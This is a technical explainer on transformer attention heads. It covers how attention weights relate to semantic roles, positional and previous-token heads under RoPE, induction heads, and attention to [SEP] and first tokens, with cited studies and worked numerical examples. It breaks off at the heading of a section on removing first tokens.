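# Attention patterns and semantic roles in transformers: positional offsets, attention sinks and similar heads

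## How an attention head works and what a semantic role is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and revises those vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns attention weights, which set how much every token draws from every other token. These weights are easy to print out, so researchers often examine them for signs that a model relates words by meaning. Vaswani and colleagues already did this in the 2017 paper, noting that many heads "appear to exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure" of sentences.

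In "The panther was punched by the tiger", a sentence adapted from an example in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the tiger is the agent because it did the punching. Suppose a head gives most of its weight to "tiger" when it updates the vector for "punched". The head might be picking out agents, or it might always attend to the word three places to the right, the noun after "by", or the last noun in the sentence. One sentence is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Across many sentences, a good deal of attention does follow simple rules. Positional heads give most weight to a token at a set distance, and attention sinks, often a separator or the first token, collect weight regardless of their meaning.

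### One head, step by step

The running vector for a token is its residual stream, so called because each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$. A head has four learned matrices, and three of them turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

(Some implementations also add a constant to each.) The query belongs to the token that the head is updating, the key and value to a token it may draw from. The head scores each pair with a dot product, multiplying the query and key coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results, and then divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of coordinates in a key:

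$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into shares:

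$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, and its fourth matrix, the output projection $W^O$, converts the sum to the full length of the residual stream:

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to $x_i$. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, so only attention can move information about "tiger" into the vector for "punched".

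A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. The input is "tiger punched panther", and the head is updating "punched". Keys have four coordinates, so the divisor is 2. The query for "punched" is (2, 1, 0, 0), and the keys are (2, 0, 0, 0) for "tiger", (0, 0, 1, 0) for "punched" and (0, 2, 0, 0) for "panther". Values have only two coordinates to keep the table short.

| Token | Dot product | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
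|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0.3, 0) | (0.20, 0) |
| punched | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) |
| panther | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |

The weighted values sum to (0.20, 1.07). If the output projection copies these two numbers into two coordinates of the residual stream, the head adds 0.20 to one coordinate and 1.07 to the other at the position of "punched".

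The weights always sum to 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from all three scores in the table leaves the weights unchanged. If all three tokens match equally poorly, each gets a weight of one third. A head therefore always attends to something, and a large weight on a token means only that its score was higher than the others.

The weight is also only one of two factors in what the head moves. "Tiger" gets two thirds of the weight in the table and contributes a vector of length 0.20, while "panther" gets a quarter and contributes 0.98. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this explicit by rewriting the head's output as

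$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = x W^V W^O$$

Leaving out the constants, an attention head's output is the sum of a vector $f(x)$ for each token, multiplied by that token's attention weight. Researchers measured the length of $f(x)$ in BERT, a language model from Google, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length averaged 22% of the mean. In one head in the second layer, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so one token's contribution could be 13 times as large as another's with the same weight.

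### Bidirectional and causal models, and how to read an attention map

Much of the evidence on attention patterns comes from BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model to fill in words hidden at random from a passage, using the text on both sides of each gap. Its attention is therefore bidirectional, meaning that any token can attend to any other, before or after it. The base version has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. BERT also adds special tokens to its input. [CLS] comes at the start, and its final vector serves as a summary of the whole input for classification tasks. [SEP] marks the end of each stretch of text. These tokens are not words in the sentence, but they have queries, keys and values like any other token and receive a share of the same attention weight.

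Models in the GPT and Llama families are causal. They learn to predict the next token, so a token must not use information from later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this in the half of their translation model that writes the output by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later tokens get no weight and the weights of the remaining tokens sum to 1. In the example above, "punched" could no longer attend to "panther", and its weights would become 0.881 on "tiger" and 0.119 on itself. "Tiger" is the first token, so it can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1 whatever its query and key are.

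The restriction limits how heads can link a verb to its agent. In "The panther was punched by the tiger", the verb comes before the agent, so no head in a causal model can attend from "punched" to "tiger". The model could link them only by attending from "tiger" back to "punched", or through some later token such as the full stop. In the active sentence "The tiger punched the panther", the verb can attend to the agent directly. A causal model would need links in opposite directions for the same role. For this reason, Denning and colleagues analysed heads only in BERT, although they studied three causal models in other ways.

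Researchers usually display a head's weights as an attention map, a square grid with a row for each token the head updates and a column for each token it draws information from. Darker cells mark larger weights. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted BERT's maps by shape. A vertical stripe means that every token gives weight to the same token, which in BERT is mostly [CLS] or [SEP]. A diagonal line means that each token attends to a token at the same distance from itself. If the line runs just left of the main diagonal, each token attends to the one before it, and if it runs just right, to the one after. In a causal model, everything above the main diagonal is blank.

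An agent head's map would have neither shape. Its dark cell in the row for "punched" would be three columns to the right of the diagonal in the passive sentence and one column to the left in the active one. Kovaleva and colleagues classed maps without a regular shape as "heterogeneous" and thought these were the most likely to contain linguistic information. That is a reasonable guess about where to look, but a map could be irregular for many other reasons.

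### Semantic roles and grammatical relations

A semantic role is the part that a participant plays in an event. *Semantic Role Labeling*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2023), defines the agent as the volitional causer of an event and the theme as the participant that the event most directly affects. Denning and colleagues call the participant acted on the patient, which here is the animal that is punched.

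Grammatical relations such as subject and object describe how a sentence is built, and they line up with roles only some of the time. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the gap with the verb "break". The subject is the agent in "John broke the window", the instrument in "The rock broke the window" and the theme in "The window broke". With "punched", the passive is enough to separate the two, and it separates both from distance:

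| Sentence | Agent | Subject of "punched" | Word before "punched" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther. | tiger | tiger | tiger |
| The panther was punched by the tiger. | tiger | panther | was |
| The tiger was punched by the panther. | panther | tiger | was |
| It was the panther that the tiger punched. | tiger | tiger | tiger |

All three columns agree for simple active sentences, which make up much of ordinary English. So on most text, a head that tracks subjects, or just the previous word, will look like it tracks agents.

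FrameNet, a database of English sentences annotated by hand, uses more specific roles. It groups words by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame, and gives each frame its own roles, called frame elements. Johnson and Fillmore's *The FrameNet tagset for frame-semantic and syntactic coding of predicate-argument structure* uses the example of a commercial transaction, with the elements Buyer, Seller, Goods and Money. The Buyer is the subject of "buy", and the Seller follows "from". The Seller is the subject of "sell", and the Buyer is the object or follows "to". The Goods are the subject of "cost", and the Seller is left out of the sentence. Kovaleva and colleagues compared BERT's heads with frame elements like these.

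Linguists have never agreed on one list of roles. Most sets have about a dozen, according to Jurafsky and Martin, but even the agent is hard to define formally, because agents are typically animate and act on purpose, but not every agent does both. PropBank, another annotated collection, largely avoids the problem by numbering the roles separately for each sense of each verb. A result about heads and roles therefore always depends on which list was used. For example, a head that separates givers from receivers may not separate buyers from sellers.

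Language models pick up role information in training. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small causal models on Wikipedia text, froze the transformer layers, and fitted a simple linear readout to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" In the largest model, with 57 million parameters in its layers, the predicted answers scored 44.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. The same set-up with untrained layers scored 26.1, and training the whole model on the task raised the score to 65.8. The tokens' starting vectors could also adapt while the readout was trained. But each word has the same starting vector in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", so the frozen attention must have helped tell the biter from the bitten. These results don't establish whether a single head does this.

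### What a clean match would require

A head that matches the agent role should pick out the agent across constructions, including ones where the agent is not the subject. Testing only active and passive sentences is too easy because, as Denning and colleagues point out, a classifier could judge whether two such sentences mean the same from the order of the nouns and the presence of "by", without representing roles. They therefore wrote sentences in 12 constructions, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", each in two versions with the roles swapped. They trained their classifier on ten constructions at a time and tested it on the other two.

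The head should also do better than distance alone. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated the word that gets the most weight as a head's prediction, and compared each head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at one set distance. For nouns that modify another noun, as "stock" does in "stock price", BERT's best head found the modified noun 70.4% of the time, while always choosing the next word scored 70.2%. For semantic roles, this baseline is easier to beat, because no single distance finds the agent in both active and passive sentences. A head that tracks grammatical subjects could beat it easily and still wrongly choose the panther as the agent in "The panther was punched by the tiger". Beating the baseline is therefore weak evidence that a head tracks a semantic role, unless the head also finds the right word across different constructions.

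Even a head that passes both tests might not affect what the model does, because the model may not use the head's output. Attention weights cannot show whether it does. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of over 150 studies, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) repeat a warning from earlier work that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". The usual check is ablation, which means removing or neutralising the head and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

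Ablation also has limits, because it can show that a head matters without showing what information the head carries. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, removing five heads damaged answers to sums with clock times far more than it damaged other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt to test whether the model would add instead. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control copy from a prompt with the same computation raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying broad context from the prompt, not an instruction to add.

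The equivalent experiment for a semantic role would copy a head's output from "The tiger punched the panther" into "The panther punched the tiger" and check whether the model then outputs the wrong attacker. Denning and colleagues analysed only the weights and left the effect on the model's behaviour to future work.

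## Heads that attend to a fixed distance

Some heads attend mostly to a neighbouring token. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each up to 128 tokens long, and averaged the weight each head gave to nearby tokens. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half their weight to the previous token. Five others, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, gave more than half to the next token. A head that spread its weight evenly over 128 tokens would give each one less than 1%.

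A head could average 50% by giving the previous token all its weight half the time and none otherwise. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used a rule that excludes such heads. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and examined the 48 heads in the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell at the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always the token just before or just after. The largest weight averaged more than 0.8 in every positional head, which left less than 0.2 on average for all other tokens combined.

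Voita and colleagues also estimated how much each head contributed to the model's output. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the model's top choice for the next word and works backwards through the network, dividing that score among the parts that produced it. In each layer, a few heads received most of the score, and most of the positional heads were among them. The positional heads were also among the last removed when the researchers pruned the encoder.

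### Counts in open-weight language models

The most recent counts come from *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models are causal, so none of their heads attend to the next token. The paper ran the models on 500 long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and listed every head whose average weight at some short distance was at least 0.1. By this measure, 39 of the 448 heads in Gemma-7B and 50 of the 1,024 in Llama3-8B-Instruct attend to the previous token, and 77 and 61, respectively, attend to the current token. Only six heads in Gemma and seven in Llama reach the threshold at distance 2, and only one in each at distance 4.

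The threshold of 0.1 is far above the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly over thousands of tokens, but it is much looser than Clark's 50%. One first-layer head in Gemma passes it at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the head attends to a short window rather than a single position.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) sorts all the attention in Mistral-7B into categories by where it went, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Of the weight that was not on attention sinks, 8.1% went to the previous token, 7.2% to the current token, and 18.1% to the tokens two to eight places back. The previous token was the largest category for 214 of the 1,024 heads. But the largest category held only 23% of the median head's remaining weight, and just one head came close to putting all its remaining weight in one category. When the short-distance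 categories were merged, 191 heads counted as almost purely local.

| Model | Heads | Rule | Heads that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 144 | over 50% of weight on the previous token | 4 |
| BERT-base | 144 | over 50% of weight on the next token | 5 |
| Gemma-7B | 448 | at least 10% of weight on the previous token | 39 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | at least 10% of weight on the previous token | 50 |
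| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | previous token is the largest of the categories, sinks excluded | 214 |

The rules differ too much for the table to show whether positional heads have become more or less common since BERT. In Mistral, at least, a general preference for nearby tokens is much more common than attention to one exact distance.

A diagonal line in an attention map also doesn't show why the head attends at that distance. Neighbouring words are often grammatically related, so a head that matched adjectives to nouns would produce part of a diagonal on ordinary English. Cheng and colleagues ruled this out for most of the heads they listed by repeating the measurement on 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens. Most heads kept more than half of their average weight at the same distance, and many had more weight there than before.

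*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) describes a related test that shuffles the input tokens. A head counts as positional if its attention weights stay at the same positions when the tokens move, and as symbolic if the weights follow the tokens. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) reports positional and symbolic scores for the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Symbolic behaviour predominates, so heads that attend by distance alone are a minority in that model.

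### How a head computes distance

A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying a query and a key, and the score doesn't depend on the distance between the tokens unless the model supplies position information. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that a single head without this information cannot attend reliably to the previous token. If the input is a start token followed by "tiger tiger", the two copies of "tiger" have the same vector, so they have the same key and get the same score, and neither can receive more than half the weight. The proof covers one head on its own, such as a head in the first layer. Several layers together might still recover positions in a causal model, because each token can attend to a different number of earlier tokens.

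BERT supplies position by adding a learned vector for each place in the input to the vector of the token that stands there. Write $e_i$ for the token's own vector and $p_i$ for the position vector, so that $x_i = e_i + p_i$. Leaving out constants and normalisation, and writing $M$ for $W^Q (W^K)^\top$, the dot product of a query and a key in the first layer has four parts:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = e_i M e_j^\top + e_i M p_j^\top + p_i M e_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top$$

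The first part compares the two words, and the last compares only their positions. If training makes the last part much larger than the others, and largest when $j = i-1$, the result is a previous-token head. Later layers can do the same because the position vector remains in the residual stream. With learned position vectors, the formula doesn't link the match between positions 5 and 4 to the match between positions 90 and 89, so training has to produce both.

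The original transformer used fixed sines and cosines as position vectors. Suppose that two coordinates of $p_i$ are $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, a point that moves around a circle by the angle $\omega$ with each token. If $M$ rotates this pair forward by another $\omega$, the last part of the score becomes $\cos(\omega(i-j-1))$. This is largest at $j = i-1$ for every $i$, so the same matrix favors the previous token at every position.

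Gemma, Llama and many other recent models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which applies the rotation to the queries and keys and adds nothing to the token vectors. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $m$ turns by $g_m$ radians per token, where

$$g_m = 10{,}000^{-2(m-1)/d_k}$$

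The first pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the last by roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian. Some models replace 10,000 with a larger number, such as 500,000 in Llama 3.

The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. If the query is at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, RoPE has turned the first by $g_m i$ and the second by $g_m j$, so the angle between them changes by $g_m(i-j)$. With $\Delta = i-j$ for the distance back to the key's token, the score is

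$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m |q_i^{(m)}|\,|k_j^{(m)}| \cos(g_m \Delta + a_m - b_m)$$

where $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the directions of the two arrows before any rotation. Absolute position has dropped out, and only the distance and the unrotated queries and keys remain.

### A worked example

Barbero and colleagues use this formula to build a previous-token head. Give every token the same query and the same key, so that the words make no difference, and point the key one rotation step ahead of the query. The key one place back has turned one step less than the query, so the two arrows line up exactly. If the arrows are long enough to make the highest score 10, and the pair turns by 1 radian per token, the score at distance $\Delta$ is

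$$s(\Delta) = 10\cos(\Delta - 1)$$

At distances 0 to 4 the scores are 5.4, 10, 5.4, −4.2 and −9.9. After the softmax, the previous token gets 98% of the weight, and the current token and the token two back get about 1% each. Longer arrows would bring the previous token's weight as close to 100% as desired.

However, the rotation repeats every 6.28 radians, so at distance 7 the arrows have gone almost all the way round and the score is back up to 9.6. A second pair of coordinates that turns half as fast fixes this by adding the term $10\cos(0.5(\Delta-1))$, which is −9.9 at distance 7 and cancels the false peak. In the table, each softmax runs over all eight distances.

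| Distance | Score, one pair | Weight, one pair | Score, two pairs | Weight, two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 0.6% | 14.2 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 59.1% | 20.0 | 99.4% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.6% | 14.2 | 0.3% |
| 3 | −4.2 | 0.0% | 1.2 | 0.0% |
| 4 | −9.9 | 0.0% | −9.2 | 0.0% |
| 5 | −6.5 | 0.0% | −10.7 | 0.0% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.0% | −5.2 | 0.0% |
| 7 | 9.6 | 39.7% | −0.3 | 0.0% |

The two pairs nearly line up again at distance 14, where the score reaches 18.8. A third, slower pair would cancel that peak too. Qwen2.5-7B has 64 pairs per head and Gemma 7B has 128, enough to leave one sharp peak over a long text.

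The same construction works for other distances if the key points further ahead. Other position encodings are less flexible. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from the score that grows steadily with distance, so position alone can never favour the token two places back over the token one place back. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares encodings on a task that requires selecting the token at a set distance. With ALiBi, accuracy was about 97% at distance 1 but only 11 to 13% at distance 2, where the model kept selecting the previous token. Guessing would give 5%. With RoPE, the model could select the token at any of the distances tested. A learned bias for each distance, as in Google's T5 models, also allowed this, but accuracy fell from 100% to 44% as the inputs grew longer.

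### Fast and slow rotations in trained models

Trained heads come close to this construction. Cheng and colleagues examined the pre-rotation queries and keys of positional heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each model, the queries, the keys or both pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with a single direction accounting for more than 90% of the squared length on average. The lengths also barely varied. The score is therefore approximately a sum of cosines of the distance, as in the example, with the same heights and starting angles for every pair of tokens.

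Cheng and colleagues traced the tendency of different words to produce the same query in the first layer to two causes. In Gemma and Llama, the tokens' starting vectors all share a large common component, and the head's matrices pick out that component and suppress the differences between words. Qwen adds a constant to each query and key, and the researchers attribute the effect to the constant's size.

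The fast rotations contribute most to a head's attention at its preferred distance. When Cheng and colleagues left some of the pairs unrotated, the weight at that distance fell most for fast pairs and least for slow ones. This fits the geometry, because a pair that turns by a ten-thousandth of a radian per token moves too little to separate the previous token from the one before it.

Barbero and colleagues found the same split between fast and slow pairs in Gemma 7B by measuring the lengths of the arrows, which limit how much each pair can add to the score. Averaged over all heads, the slow pairs were by far the longest. Two first-layer heads had unusually long fast pairs, and one attended to the current token while the other attended to the previous token. Slow pairs suit matching by content because their angle hardly changes over a few hundred tokens, so a good match scores almost the same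 nearby and far away. Barbero and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B.

The previous-token head in Gemma only roughly approximates the ideal one. For seven tokens in a sample text, Barbero and colleagues compared its scores with the maximum that the lengths of the queries and keys would allow. The previous token scored between 14 and 35, or 18% to 45% of the maximum. A head that attends to the current token came much closer to its own maximum. In the previous-token head, though, the current token never scored above 5.3, and after the softmax even the smallest gap between the two tokens' scores, 10.6, gives the previous token about 40,000 times as much weight.

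A head can also combine both kinds of rotation. Barbero and colleagues describe a Gemma head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as when "m" follows the apostrophe in "I'm", and otherwise attends to the start token. An apostrophe one place back scores about 7, the start token about 2, and everything else around zero or below. A test on random tokens would rarely reveal such a head, because few of the tokens would be apostrophes. A rule that requires the top weight to fall at one distance 90% of the time would also miss it, even though the head's attention depends partly on distance.

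### Replacing learned heads with fixed patterns

If many heads attend only by distance, a model might work as well with the distances built in. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, tested this by training translation models in which seven of the eight heads in each of the encoder's six layers followed a fixed pattern instead of learning queries and keys. Three of these heads attended only to the current, previous and next token, respectively. The other four spread their weight over the earlier context, the later context, the whole sentence with more weight towards its end, and the whole sentence with more weight towards its start. The eighth head learned its weights as usual. In another version, the eighth head always attended to the last token, so the encoder had no learned attention weights.

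The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those in a human translation. The German models trained on 2.9 million sentence pairs and the Vietnamese models on 133,000.

| Encoder heads per layer | English to German | German to English | English to Vietnamese | Vietnamese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 29.85 | 26.15 |
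| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 31.05 | 29.16 |
| 8 fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 31.45 | 28.97 |
| 1 learned | 23.87 | 30.17 | 28.67 | 25.03 |

With plenty of data, fixing seven heads lowered the score by about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. With little data, it raised the score by up to 3 points, presumably because the model no longer had to learn the patterns from few examples. The fixed heads also contributed to performance, since models with one learned head and no fixed ones scored lower in every column of the results table. When Raganato and colleagues trained German translation models on 11.5 million sentence pairs, the fully learned encoder scored 0.23 points higher in one direction and 0.60 higher in the other.

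The researchers then disabled one pattern at a time in the trained models. In the German models, scores fell by 3.05 and 3.26 points without the previous-token heads, by 2.08 and 1.36 without the next-token heads, and by only 0.58 and 0.78 without the learned heads. Disabling the heads that attended to the current token made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the residual stream already carries each token's own vector forward.

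The learned head did seem to matter for choosing between the meanings of ambiguous words. One test measures how often a model prefers a correct translation to one that renders a word in the wrong sense. German-to-English models with a full decoder got 83.1% right with eight learned heads and 83.4% with one. Switching off that one learned head lowered accuracy to 81.6%. With a one-layer decoder, which has less capacity to make up for the encoder, the three figures were 80.4%, 79.3% and 76.1%. Attention by distance therefore seems to leave out some information about meaning, although a full decoder recovers most of it.

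These results show that a translation encoder can do without attention weights that depend on the words. The encoder may still need information about grammar and roles, because its values, output projections and feed-forward networks were still learned, as was the decoder's attention. Over six layers, information can also travel well beyond the next word. On a test of German subject-verb agreement, the models with a full decoder did as well with fixed heads as with learned ones, even when many words separated the subject from the verb.

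### The first step of an induction head

The best-understood use of a positional head is in continuing repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads in different layers that do this together. Suppose that a text begins "The tiger punched the panther" and later contains "tiger" again. The model can use the first occurrence to predict "punched":

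1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. The vector for "punched" now records that "tiger" came before.
2. In a later layer, a second head updates the new "tiger". Its query matches keys that record a preceding "tiger", so it attends to "punched".
3. The second head's output raises the probability that the next token is "punched".

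The second head is the induction head. Olsson and colleagues define it by two behaviours on a repeated random sequence of tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it makes that following token more likely as the next output. The rule works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It depends on the first step, because otherwise the key for "punched" would contain nothing about "tiger" for the second head to match.

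One experiment tested this dependence by changing the architecture. A model with one layer cannot form the pair, because the second head needs the output of the first. Olsson and colleagues gave each head a learned mixture of two keys, the token's own and the previous token's:

$$k_j' = \lambda k_j + (1-\lambda) k_{j-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The change puts information about the previous token directly into the key, which would otherwise require a previous-token head. One-layer models with the change became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, which ordinary one-layer models barely learn to do. Larger models with the change learned to do this earlier in training than those without it.

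In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this ability. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their largest models. Their evidence there was that induction heads and the ability appeared together early in training. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, adds ablations for larger models. In every model tested, including three with about a billion active parameters, removing a group of three to six induction heads impaired the completion of repeated pairs much more than removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. In the three largest models, previous-token and induction heads both formed within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training.

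Oskin's study of Mistral is consistent with this. Oskin took the 16 heads with the most previous-token attention and tested whether the tokens they attended to helped to predict the model's next output. These heads added almost nothing to a simple forecast from word counts, while heads that copied from an earlier occurrence of the current word added the most. Previous-token heads therefore seem to contribute little to the prediction directly, and to matter because later heads can use the information they move.

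### What a positional head carries

A positional head has the same attention map for every sentence, but its output varies because the values come from the words at the fixed distance it attends to. *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) shows this with a search tool. The user picks a token and a head, and the tool compares the head's output at that token with its outputs throughout an annotated copy of *The Wizard of Oz*. It then lists the 50 closest matches with their parts of speech and grammatical relations.

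Hoover and colleagues tried this on a head in BERT's third layer that attends to the next word, starting from "of" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". In all 50 matches the head attended to the following word, as expected of a positional head. The matches also tended to be prepositions followed by a possessive such as "his" or "her". The head's output therefore distinguished a possessive after a preposition from other following words, although its attention weights did not. This was one search from one word, so it doesn't show how much grammatical information such heads carry in general.

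In "The tiger punched the panther", a previous-token head moves information about the agent, "tiger", to the verb. In "The panther was punched by the tiger", it moves information about "was", which helps to mark the sentence as passive and "panther" as the patient. Later layers could use this information to determine who punched whom, even though the head selects tokens by distance alone.

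## How much attention goes to separators and first tokens, and what it carries

Positional heads attend to a nearby word regardless of the sentence's content, but other heads put most of their weight on tokens that are hardly words. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, [SEP]. Most inputs had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so evenly spread attention would give the pair 1/64 of the total. The actual share is more than 30 times as large.

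In BERT, early heads often attend to [CLS], middle heads to [SEP], and late heads to full stops and commas. These tokens are almost always available. [CLS] and [SEP] appear in every input and BERT's training never masks them, and only "the" is more common than full stops and commas. A second version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, showed a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

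### The argument that attention to [SEP] is a no-op

Clark and colleagues found that the heads updating [SEP] give more than 90% of their weight to [SEP] itself and to the other [SEP]. This is evidence against the explanation that [SEP] holds a summary of its passage for other tokens to read, because the heads would normally have to attend broadly over the passage to build one. A little information could still get in through the remaining weight.

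They proposed instead that attention to [SEP] is a no-op, which lets a head add almost nothing when its usual function doesn't apply. Their example is a head in layer 8 in which direct objects attend to their verbs. In "The tiger punched the panther", such a head should link "panther" to "punched". Words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head. Because the attention weights must sum to 1, a token that isn't a direct object still has to attend to something. This evidence came from inspecting examples, not from a count over all heads.

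Clark and colleagues then measured how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's error in predicting hidden words. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, these gradients become very small for [SEP]. The formula for a head's output shows what that can mean. If $L$ is the error and $y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ is the head's output, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} \cdot f(x_j)$$

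The gradient is small if the vector $f(x_j)$ is short or if it points in a direction that has little effect on the prediction, and the gradient alone can't distinguish these cases. The gradient also measures the effect of changing each attention weight on its own, but in the model any weight taken from [SEP] must go to other tokens.

### Multiplying the weight by the length of the vector

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the no-op explanation by measuring the vectors themselves. They replaced the attention weight with the length of what each token contributes:

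$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

For example, if a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 and its vector has length 0.1, [SEP] contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If "tiger" gets the remaining weight of 0.1 and its vector has length 4, it contributes 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

In BERT, too, [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation dominate the attention weights in many layers, but their contributions are generally small when each weight is multiplied by the length of the token's vector. Kobayashi and colleagues also compared weights and lengths using Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if the tokens with the largest weights always have the shortest vectors and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

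| Token type | Correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

Heavy attention to [SEP] tends to go with a short vector, and the two largely cancel. The no-op explanation predicts this cancellation, which the gradients did not settle. Ordinary words show almost no such relation, so their attention weights are less misleading on average.

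BERT also uses vector length to reduce the contribution of common words. The correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and its vector length was 0.75, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06.

The method also recovered information about meaning that weights had obscured. Kobayashi and colleagues trained models to translate German into English and examined the attention from the decoder, which writes the translation, to the source sentence. To test whether this attention showed which German word corresponds to each English one, they paired each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the largest weighted vector, and compared the pairs with human annotations. The scores below are alignment error rates (lower is better) for the best layer in each setting,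 averaged over five training runs.

| Matching the German word to | Weight alone | Weight and vector |
|---|---|---|
| the English word the decoder has just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| the English word it is about to write | 47.7 | 41.4 |

Two programs built for word alignment, fast_align and GIZA++, score 28.4 and 21.0. With weighted vectors, the translation model goes from slightly worse than fast_align to slightly better. Part of the difference comes from the end-of-sentence token, which often receives a heavy weight but has a short vector. The choice of English word matters even more than the choice of measure, because early layers tend to attend to the translation of the word just read and later layers to the translation of the next word.

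A vector's length is still an incomplete measure of its effect. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a short vector can matter if later layers respond strongly to its direction.

### Removing the first tokens from a causal model

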